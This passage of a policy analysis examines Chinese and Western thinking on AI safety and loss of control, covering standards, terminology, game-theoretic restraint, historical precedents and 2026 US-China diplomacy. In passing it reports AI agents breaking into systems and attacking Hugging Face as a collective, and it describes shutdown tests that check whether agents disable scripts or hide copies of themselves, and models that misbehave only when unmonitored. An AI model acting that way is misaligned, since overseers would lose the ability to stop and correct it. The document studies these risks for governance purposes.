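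CAICT gave loss of control a much lower priority in a long report that same month. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Chatbot data leaks ranked as a medium priority because the harm is fairly small but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, so it ranked this risk as medium to low.

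If a technology has to mature before its risks can become a high priority, officials will start to prepare only when the danger is close, even though methods for controlling very capable AI may take many years to develop. CAICT partly accepts this, since it also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking is more than a year old. CAICT added tests for loss of control to its benchmark three months after publishing it, and the break-in by OpenAI's models has since made the danger look less remote. CAICT does not appear to have published a revised ranking.

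People from CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the ranking, according to ChinAI. These organisations test models and supervise companies, so their view of what is urgent affects developers more directly than a theoretical journal does.

When Chinese legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, they added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. New guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Under its AI+ Plan, the government wants to spread AI throughout the economy, partly to counter falling prices and an ageing population. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, both in practice and in official statements.

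### Who influenced whom

There is some textual evidence that the scientists influenced officials. In March 2024, Yao, Xue and others agreed in Beijing on red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. Six months later, TC260 included both dangers in the first version of its framework. Xi's phrase about human control also resembles the norm Xue's committee published in 2021.

But officials could have got these ideas elsewhere. A 2019 TC260 white paper raised the concern that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, four years before the first of the joint dialogues. Official researchers also read foreign work directly. The CAICT report, for instance, cites a German study of jailbreaks and Stanford's annual index of AI progress. Chinese scientists and officials may have learned about the same dangers from the same foreign papers.

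Foreign accidents also seem to have mattered. In July 2026 the website of *Qiushi* published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026), a commentary on the break-in by OpenAI's models. Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk to support the claim that AI could escape control, and gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The commentary quotes no Chinese scientist, although Yao and Zeng had warned of the same danger many times. Zhong Yan also blames the accident partly on America's market-led approach to AI. A failure at an American company lets a Party writer discuss the danger without implying that any Chinese company has been careless.

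Much of the official language since that summer comes from Xi. The commentary, version 3.0 of the framework and the *Qiushi* essay contain almost identical passages repeating his call in Shanghai for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Officials repeat a leader's wording whether or not they share his concern, so these three texts are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They also don't show who persuaded Xi.

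The rival explanation is that the state promoted these scientists because they were useful abroad. CnAISDA fits this explanation well, since it launched in Paris, had a website only in English, and let China join discussions that other countries' safety institutes had begun. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in those discussions, but they also think the scientists' own concern is genuine. These views are compatible, because a government can choose spokespeople for their reputation abroad, and they can use the position to argue at home for what they already believed.

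TC260 releases the framework each year at a domestic cybersecurity event, and Sheehan and Singer judge that it is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, so its usefulness abroad does not explain it. They also point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. Party leaders therefore have their own reason to fear such an AI, and the scientists may only have had to convince them that the danger was real.

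The scientists' influence is easier to see in what officials talk about than in what companies must do. Companies must label AI-generated content and keep forbidden material out of their models' answers, but officials wanted those rules long before CnAISDA existed. A standard from Zhou's working group requiring every developer to test for loss of control before releasing a model would be much better evidence that the scientists had changed policy. The priorities TC260 set in April 2026 did not include such a standard.

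## Whether Chinese and Western statements mean the same thing

Scientists, Chinese standards bodies and Western developers use many of the same terms but attach different requirements to them. Even if TC260 required every developer to test for loss of control, an American company would still want to know what counts as a failure for a Chinese model and who is allowed to switch the model off.

| Phrase | Scientists' joint statements | Chinese standards and pledges | Western developers' frameworks |
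|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | No system copies or improves itself without human approval and help | People make the final decision at critical stages and can stop the system | No general duty, but a company may count loss of control among its severe risks |
| Red line | The same limits for every developer | None in the industry pledge; a voluntary one at Shanghai AI Laboratory | A threshold that each company sets for itself |
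| Safety testing | Developers prove to a government that a system won't cross a red line | A review before launch, with political content at the top of the list | Tests for the dangerous abilities a company has decided to track |

The scientists' column comes from the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. The Chinese column combines TC260's framework, the AI Industry Alliance's pledge and the internet regulator's standards. The last column is based on what developers promised in Seoul.

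Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Western developers agree in substance on red lines. Both name a dangerous ability, measure it, and expect the developer to stop if no safeguard is good enough. An engineer in San Francisco could run the Shanghai tests for biological risk. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 shares only the term with them, because it recommended "red lines" without naming any.

Chinese and Western safety testers both try to make a model misbehave, but they disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the main drafters of the Chinese standard had helped to write. They test whether a model knows, for example, that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that a work of public art can be a form of extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture.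 Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's recommended a few and added some official ones. Western safety testers would not worry about a model that simply answered the question. Questions of this sort also would not reveal whether a model that gives the approved answers can copy itself to another machine.

"Human control" is the hardest phrase to interpret. The usual official formula is still *anquan kekong* ("safe/secure and controllable"), from the 2019 principles, and on 1 December 2026 People's Daily quoted Xi Jinping using it at the World AI Conference that July. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of expert comments on that speech, cautions that such language can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. It finds more significance in another word Xi used, *shikong* (失控),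 "loss of control". He had used it in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI. He also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. DigiChina still considers it unclear whether China's leaders fear misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

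The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translation hides some of this ambiguity. In the official English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security", where "security" translates *anquan*. The Chinese text also puts *anquan* first in a list of technical qualities that AI should have, ahead of reliability, controllability and fairness. In that list, an English reader would expect "safety".

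English usage has also changed. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. A Chinese reader comparing the old and new names could reasonably ask which meaning Western governments now intend.

### The case for convergence

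In the Alliance's pledge, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment sees a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about safeguards against catastrophe, and "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries (both phrases as quoted by the China Media Project). The promises do take a similar form, since an American safety engineer would also ask for red-teaming and testing before release. But the Chinese signatories did not promise to stop at any threshold, and that promise is the part of the Seoul text that would burden a company most.

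His colleague Matt Sheehan thinks that when Chinese officials use *anquan*, always a vague word in policy documents, they have begun to include the risks that worry people abroad, including existential ones. The evidence for this has improved since he first made the argument. TC260's three frameworks became steadily more concrete about loss of control. In January 2026 CAICT distinguished the *anquan* of AI from the older *anquan* of networks and data on technical rather than ideological grounds: the risks take more varied forms, the defences are still experimental, and testing is harder.

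According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan also considers November's *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay's key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is usually translated as "intelligence explosion", but according to the post, some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Some may also read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

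The convergence Sheehan describes is in the list of dangers, and it doesn't commit him to the view that the two countries think alike. In an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he said that Americans fit every incident and every solved maths problem into the question of whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Two officials can both list "loss of control" as a danger while one expects it within three years and the other considers it a remote possibility.

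Concordia AI's case is based on its practical work. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's Brian Tse, lists projects including a study of more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk and tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biology questions. Concordia routinely runs the same tests on Chinese and American models and compares the scores, which would be hard if "deception" or "biological risk" meant something different in Chinese. However, Concordia and its partners picked the risks, so their work shows that the concepts translate well but is little evidence of how many Chinese developers use them.

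In a Financial Times article (November 2026), Samm Sacks of New America challenges the common Western claim that American researchers protect humanity while China protects only the Party. She argues that people use this claim to block new safeguards in the US. She accepts that censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation, but points to a September report on frontier risks, linked to the Cyberspace Administration, that a reader could mistake for an American or European memo. The report covers risks ranging from attacks on hospitals and power systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends evaluating systems before deployment.

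Sacks also describes rules that protect ordinary users, which a Western consumer lawyer would readily call safety rules and which have little to do with extinction or the Party. New Chinese regulations cover companion chatbots whose conversations could lead to self-harm or suicide, and some companies were so anxious to comply that they pulled their AI agents from app stores. China's highest court ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury and damage.

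### The case that political security comes first

Colville wrote his critique for the China Media Project in July 2025, partly in response to Singer and Sheehan and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville argues that the pledge and the regulator's standards should be read together. Most of the companies that signed the pledge also helped with the standards, so the standards are probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the standards.

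That last fact can support either side. It may show that Chinese scientists bring the Party's definition with them into international work. It may equally show that the same people use *anquan* in two senses and know which one a given meeting is about. Colville's article was right about what companies had to do in 2025, but officials have since added the second and third TC260 frameworks and CAICT's tests for loss of control.

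The best recent evidence on his side is Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026. Chen is the minister of state security, and his ministry handles both espionage and domestic political security. Caixin reports that he published it in *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信), a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. He took six risks in this order:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
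- **Cyberattacks.** He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI attacks AI.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign products.
- **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, biased data and unclear liability outrun the law.
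- **War.** AI is moving from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one.

Loss of control isn't on the list, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen does discuss OpenClaw, the agent that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster". He worries that an outsider could remotely take over the agent's full access to a user's computer, or that the user's data could leak, whereas an alignment researcher would worry about what the agent might do by itself with that access.

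In the English translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the "baseline requirement". A few lines later he wants AI development to be "beneficial, safe, and equitable". Chen almost certainly used the same Chinese word both times, and the translator had to choose between "security" and "safe" in English.

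Lee builds her argument largely on this essay. She works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, and she thinks Americans misread the Chinese debate because they look for the American debate in it. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast to build more capable models when nobody can test them well. She thinks the main Chinese argument is about control and speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy, with agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030, but it fears that this will weaken its control over information, data and social order. Chen's remedies fit her reading. He wants stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online content, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he doesn't propose slowing down.

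Lee's employer has an interest in this question. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists it among the groups that appear to have persuaded the Biden administration that the US was racing China to AGI, and evidence that Beijing doesn't share American worries fits that view. Her account is still fair in most respects. She acknowledges that China has a community concerned with frontier risk, and that the two bureaucratic camps she describes overlap.

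The overlap is larger than she needs for her argument. On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, TC260 published its third framework. The Cyberspace Administration backs both the framework and the journal that published the essay. The essay's list of AI risks omits loss of control, while the framework treats early signs of it as already present. As minister of state security, Chen naturally starts with hostile forces. His essay is good evidence of what the security services care about most, but weaker evidence of what *anquan* means to the engineers who draft standards.

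### Chinese doubts about Western warnings

Many people in China accept that AI is risky but distrust the Americans who warn about it. Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, an Austrian newspaper article, that Chinese developers tend to dismiss Silicon Valley's alarm as hypocrisy and that losing control of AI is seen as a purely American problem.

Part of this is a feeling that the fear of runaway AI is foreign. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, contrasts the Californian nightmare of an unstoppable machine with how Beijing might respond, by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Some Americans agree that their fears and hopes about AI have local roots. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction Western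 AI developers read when young has deeply shaped them. In the same article, Zilan Qian explains that Chinese scientists tend to expect general AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. That expectation gives them less reason to fear a sudden intelligence explosion inside a data centre.

The weakest part of this view is the belief that people can unplug a misbehaving model. That would work on a model in a Chinese data centre whose operators had noticed the problem, but not on copies of an open-weight model running in other countries, or on a model that misbehaved only when unmonitored.

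*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that fear of AI is not specific to one culture, because common sense about danger is much the same among Chinese people, Americans, Inuit and Brazilians. It quotes a Chinese saying to that effect. Huang, Zhang Bo and Zeng are good evidence for this, because they worried about machines beyond human control long before the current alarm in America. The essay adds that some Chinese scientists' views are vague on the details, perhaps because fewer people have argued with them.

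The suspicion of commercial motives is easier to defend, because the companies that describe AI as a threat to humanity continue to build and sell it. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that their leaders blame China for the race, even though the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and everyone else gets weak versions. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is grotesque, but Zhang found that readers in China's online tech communities overwhelmingly supported him. To them, a warning that powerful models are too dangerous to give away sounds commercially motivated.

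Others see containment. One version of this view is Chen's fourth risk, that countries with a lead in AI cite "national security" while they restrict chips, write the standards and close their ecosystems. Chinese state media used the phrase "Cold War playbook" in September about an American proposal to slow frontier development, and the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering".

The suspicion has some basis in what Americans have said and done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports export controls against China because he believes that AI could bring enormous power and that democracies should therefore dominate it. When Zhang explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who has worked around AI for years, the acquaintance was baffled that the reasoning was so simple and kept asking what else there was. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also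 funded a great deal of AI safety research, funded two of the think tanks that helped make the race with China a priority in Washington. A Chinese analyst who traces the funding will find a real connection between people who fear AI and people who want to hold China back.

Zhang thinks such analysts then go wrong by studying balance sheets and opinion polls and looking for a coordinated plot. In her view, they miss how sincere the Americans' beliefs are and how bitterly Americans disagree with one another. A warning can be sincere, profitable and convenient for hawks at once, and none of this affects whether it is true.

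Western warnings about AI reach Chinese readers despite distrust of their source. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September 2026 report in the Party-run Global Times that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) offers climate change as a precedent. Chinese policymakers were not always convinced that climate change mattered, but Chan thinks they now sincerely believe it does, and he dates a turning point to the late 2000s. He expects the same of AI safety only if it becomes a domestic priority and stops looking like a foreign demand.

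### How far the same words carry

Whether these differences matter depends on the hazard. They matter least when the hazard is an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen. A Chinese official might fear the disorder after an outbreak and an American scientist might fear extinction, but both would ask the model the same laboratory questions and fail it for the same answers, without needing to discuss their reasons.

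Chinese and Western statements are nearly as close in meaning on companion chatbots that encourage suicide, and on crime. Chen is alarmed by models that find software flaws in bulk, and the scientists wrote something similar in London. The agreement does not extend to a state's own hackers. Chen counts foreign governments among the attackers, and neither government is likely to read a rule against "AI-enabled cyberattacks" as covering its own intelligence services.

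Chinese and Western testers can check whether agents resist shutdown in the same way, despite their countries' political differences. They can order an agent to stop, see whether it does, and check whether it has disabled a script or hidden a copy of itself. A joint standard for that test seems readily achievable.

The shared words are misleading when they are applied to information. Both countries can agree to label synthetic video or punish fraud. But Colville cites the safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. The Cyberspace Administration would therefore regard a filter that keeps a model from discussing Taiwan's democracy as a safety measure, while Hilton would regard it as part of the danger. If both countries signed a promise to make AI output "safe", each would be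 promising something the other opposes.

A rule on human oversight has the same problem, though less obviously. Lee reasonably asks whose control Xi means, and Liu asks the same of Anthropic. Suppose an AI agent is removing posts from a social network. Its engineers want to halt it because it has begun deleting emergency warnings, but a ministry orders them to leave it running. The agent is "under human control" throughout because it always obeys people. The same is true of an American company's agent if the chief executive overrules the safety staff. To settle either case, the drafters would have to specify who may stop a system, who may overrule them, and who outside the organisation must be told.

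## Whether shared norms could support restraint between rivals

Even if officials from both countries agreed on who may stop an AI system and who may overrule them, each government would still have to decide, without knowing what the other would do, whether to restrain its own developers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how a shared fear of AI could change that decision and why published statements may not be enough.

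### When restraint pays

Suppose the US and China each choose between restraining their developers and racing, with payoffs invented here for illustration. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they share the danger and neither gains a lead. A country that restrains while its rival races gets 0, because it falls behind and is still affected by whatever the rival builds. The outcome depends mainly on how much each country expects to gain from racing while the other restrains.

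| A country's choice | If its rival restrains | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when leaders think winning is worth the risk | 5 | 2 |
| Race, when leaders fear what the winner would build | 3 | 2 |

When racing alone is worth 5 to a country, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 5 rather than 4, and if the rival races, it yields 2 rather than 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 4, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to American laboratories in July, when some of their staff were petitioning for a way to slow down together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins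 AI, wins", which is roughly the view that racing alone is worth 5.

If leaders in both countries came to believe that the winner of a race would probably lose control of what it had built, the payoff from racing alone might be only 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the average payoff is then 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. At an even chance, racing is better, with an average payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for restraint.

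Scientists' warnings could matter a great deal because they might persuade leaders that the payoff from racing alone is 3, not 5. But they have to persuade both governments. If Chinese leaders were convinced and American leaders were not, the Americans would race anyway, and the Chinese would have to race too. Penalties could also make racing alone less attractive. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted countries with lax rules to lose access to global markets.

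Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. With the numbers above, that is true only if both governments value racing alone at less than 4 and each is fairly confident about the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the second condition explicitly. She thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, though she doesn't think this requires trust.

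### What a signature is worth

Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China would restrain its developers if the US did the same. Chinese scientists and companies then sign a statement in favour of restraint. Signing commits them to little, so such a statement would appear 90% of the time if China intended to restrain its developers and 60% of the time if it intended to race. The statement should then raise the officials' estimate from 50% to 60%.

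Out of 100 such situations, 50 involve a country that will restrain, and it signs in 45 of them. The other 50 involve a country that will race, and it signs in 30 of them. The country will therefore restrain in 45 of the 75 cases where it signs, or 60%. A signature raises the probability of restraint from 50% to 60%, but restraint requires two thirds, so the officials should still prefer to race.

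An act that others can check is much stronger evidence of restraint if it is hard for a racing country to perform. If restraining countries perform it 90% of the time, racing countries perform it 10% of the time, and the two types are equally common, then a country that performs it has a 90% chance of being a restraining one. At that probability, the expected payoff is 3.6 for restraint and 2.9 for racing.

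Several statements could in principle be stronger evidence than one. If a second signature were fully independent of the first, it would raise the estimate to 69%, just above the threshold. But the same few people sign repeatedly, and another statement from Andrew Yao adds little to what officials already know about him.

Some visible acts are weak signals of restraint. Anyone could see that Zhipu delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks, but a company with no interest in restraint might also have accepted a delay that did it so little harm. Moonshot's decision to make its own model worse at hacking is better evidence, though outsiders have to take the company's word for how good the model would otherwise have been.

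### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Chinese scientists have helped to enforce an international norm before. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit on gene editing with the American and British academies. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had solved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The 2025 statement on superintelligence set similar conditions for developing it.

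In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Neither the 2015 statement nor Chinese health ministry rules from 2003, which prohibited the procedure but had weak penalties, had stopped him.

More than 120 Chinese scientists quickly condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment in a joint letter, calling it crazy. The People's Daily website deleted an article that had praised it as a breakthrough. The government suspended He's research, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Legislators then closed the gap in the law by making it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven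 years.

The norm did not prevent the experiment, but Chinese scientists and the state upheld it afterwards, for reasons that seem fairly clear. Scientists had set the limit in advance, and nobody could seriously argue that He Jiankui had not broken it. He announced what he had done, so nobody had to detect it. Chinese biologists also had a reputation to protect, because foreign colleagues might have come to distrust all of them. And the state had very little to lose by punishing him, since no ministry or important company depended on his work.

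Unlike He Jiankui, a Chinese laboratory that crossed a red line on self-improving AI might be one of the country's most valued companies, and punishing it could help an American rival. It could cross the line on its own servers without telling anyone, and then argue that its managers' approval of the project counted as human control. Colleagues can't be relied on to raise the alarm, since several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not make them public.

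The He Jiankui case is more encouraging about what would happen after an accident. Years of statements with no legal force had given Chinese officials a standard to apply once they wanted to act, and the statements on AI could do the same. But He Jiankui's experiment involved three children, whereas the scientists who warn about superintelligence think the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

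### Chinese scientists in nuclear arms control

The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957, but Chinese scientists stopped attending a few years later and did not return until 1985. In 1988, the US National Academy of Sciences began more regular meetings on arms control with a group of Chinese scientists. Some of the Chinese members had designed their country's nuclear weapons, so they knew what China could give up and could explain it to the government. Few of the Chinese scientists who signed the AI warnings are as close to government decisions.

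Through the exchange, the two groups produced a useful glossary of about a thousand nuclear terms in both languages, published in 2008. Nuclear specialists have also dealt with the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, by keeping it for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security, while AI specialists have not settled on a separate word for each.

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the treaty banning all tests that September. Its scientists had helped to build the expertise for the negotiations, but they were not the only reason it signed. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that Chinese leaders cared about their image and did not want to block a treaty that most countries supported. China had also hurried through a final series of tests before signing. The other declared nuclear powers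 were stopping too, and instruments around the world could detect any sizable explosion. American officials have suspected China of very small tests since then, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

The dialogue did not produce limits on the number of nuclear weapons. China had far fewer than the US and Russia, and argued that they should cut theirs first. It has since expanded its arsenal quickly. Contacts between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and collapsed after a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. In July 2024 China suspended official arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

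Chinese restraint on nuclear weapons thus held best where China had already done what it needed, others stopped at the same time, and cheating was fairly easy to detect. It failed where an agreement would have locked China into a weaker position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) predict that China will likewise reject any AI deal that leaves it permanently in second place. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear testing, because training a model produces no seismic signal and private companies do most of it. The lead in AI can shrink within months.

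### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The US and China first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers, and China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted to discuss export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, and McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, both give this account but draw different lessons from it. Later that year, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then stopped for two years.

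Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 helped revive them. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying them access. They then began to worry that American companies would have a powerful hacking tool while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. This gave China a practical reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication, whether or not its leaders believed in superintelligence.

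Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a narrower subject than loss of control. He expected talks within four to eight weeks.

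The Chinese experts quoted in the newsletter mostly wanted modest measures. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and working out in detail how to assess the risks. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

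Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described a trap much like the one in the table above, in which both countries may become less secure the harder each seeks security through a technological lead. She wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures defined by the US alone. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, gave more weight to loss of control and argued that only China and the US had the resources to lead an effective international response.

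These people did not speak for the government, but their proposals show what a Chinese expert can recommend in public. None of them proposed slowing down.

### The pacing proposal and the reply of "fearmongering"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) called for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

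He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside testers the sort of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
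- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing here does not mean halting training. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's essay was also about staying ahead of China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

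The Chinese foreign ministry replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. In ABC News, Lizzi Lee summarizes the Chinese objection: if the US wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The objection is reasonable, because chip controls already impose a slowdown that Chinese developers did not choose and their competitors do not face.

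The ministry rejected the proposal, but the third version of China's AI safety framework, published the same day, warns about the danger of self-improving AI. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in the same article that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

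Chinese scholars had already studied an earlier version of the idea. A centre at Fudan University analysed an Anthropic report on a conditional pause and concluded that a pause would be viable only if both the US and China took part. The centre did not dispute the logic, but it described Anthropic's warnings as part of the company's long-term positioning.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that American companies had not even agreed on what to limit: models' capabilities, the computing power they use, or the share of that power that goes to research. Leicht adds that if one major developer stayed out of an agreement to slow down, almost as much risk would remain, and that Trump had shown no interest in enforcing such an agreement. Singer thinks China's refusal reflects its rivalry with the US and may not last once Chinese companies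 see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

By early December Amodei had published a second essay with more detailed proposals for American law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls and argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If that is right, restraint by the US alone would have a payoff above 0, at least until China caught up. Amodei's plan would also still depend on the US lead, which makes China suspicious of the plan.

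### An incident channel and talk of guardrails

Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement. They are nearly identical, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI. The White House used the term for all AI, so its version does not promise a dialogue specifically about superintelligence.

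The next exchange was due in November, or "by November" in the White House wording given by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management, which he saw as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The incident channel is useful even between countries that are racing. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American bank, a quick explanation might keep the US from treating the break-in as an attack by the Chinese state.

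Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the US tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump told the leaders of other Pacific countries that the US opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

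Bessent reported the most specific result, that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement because it could cover every drone and targeting system. But Udinmwen notes that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

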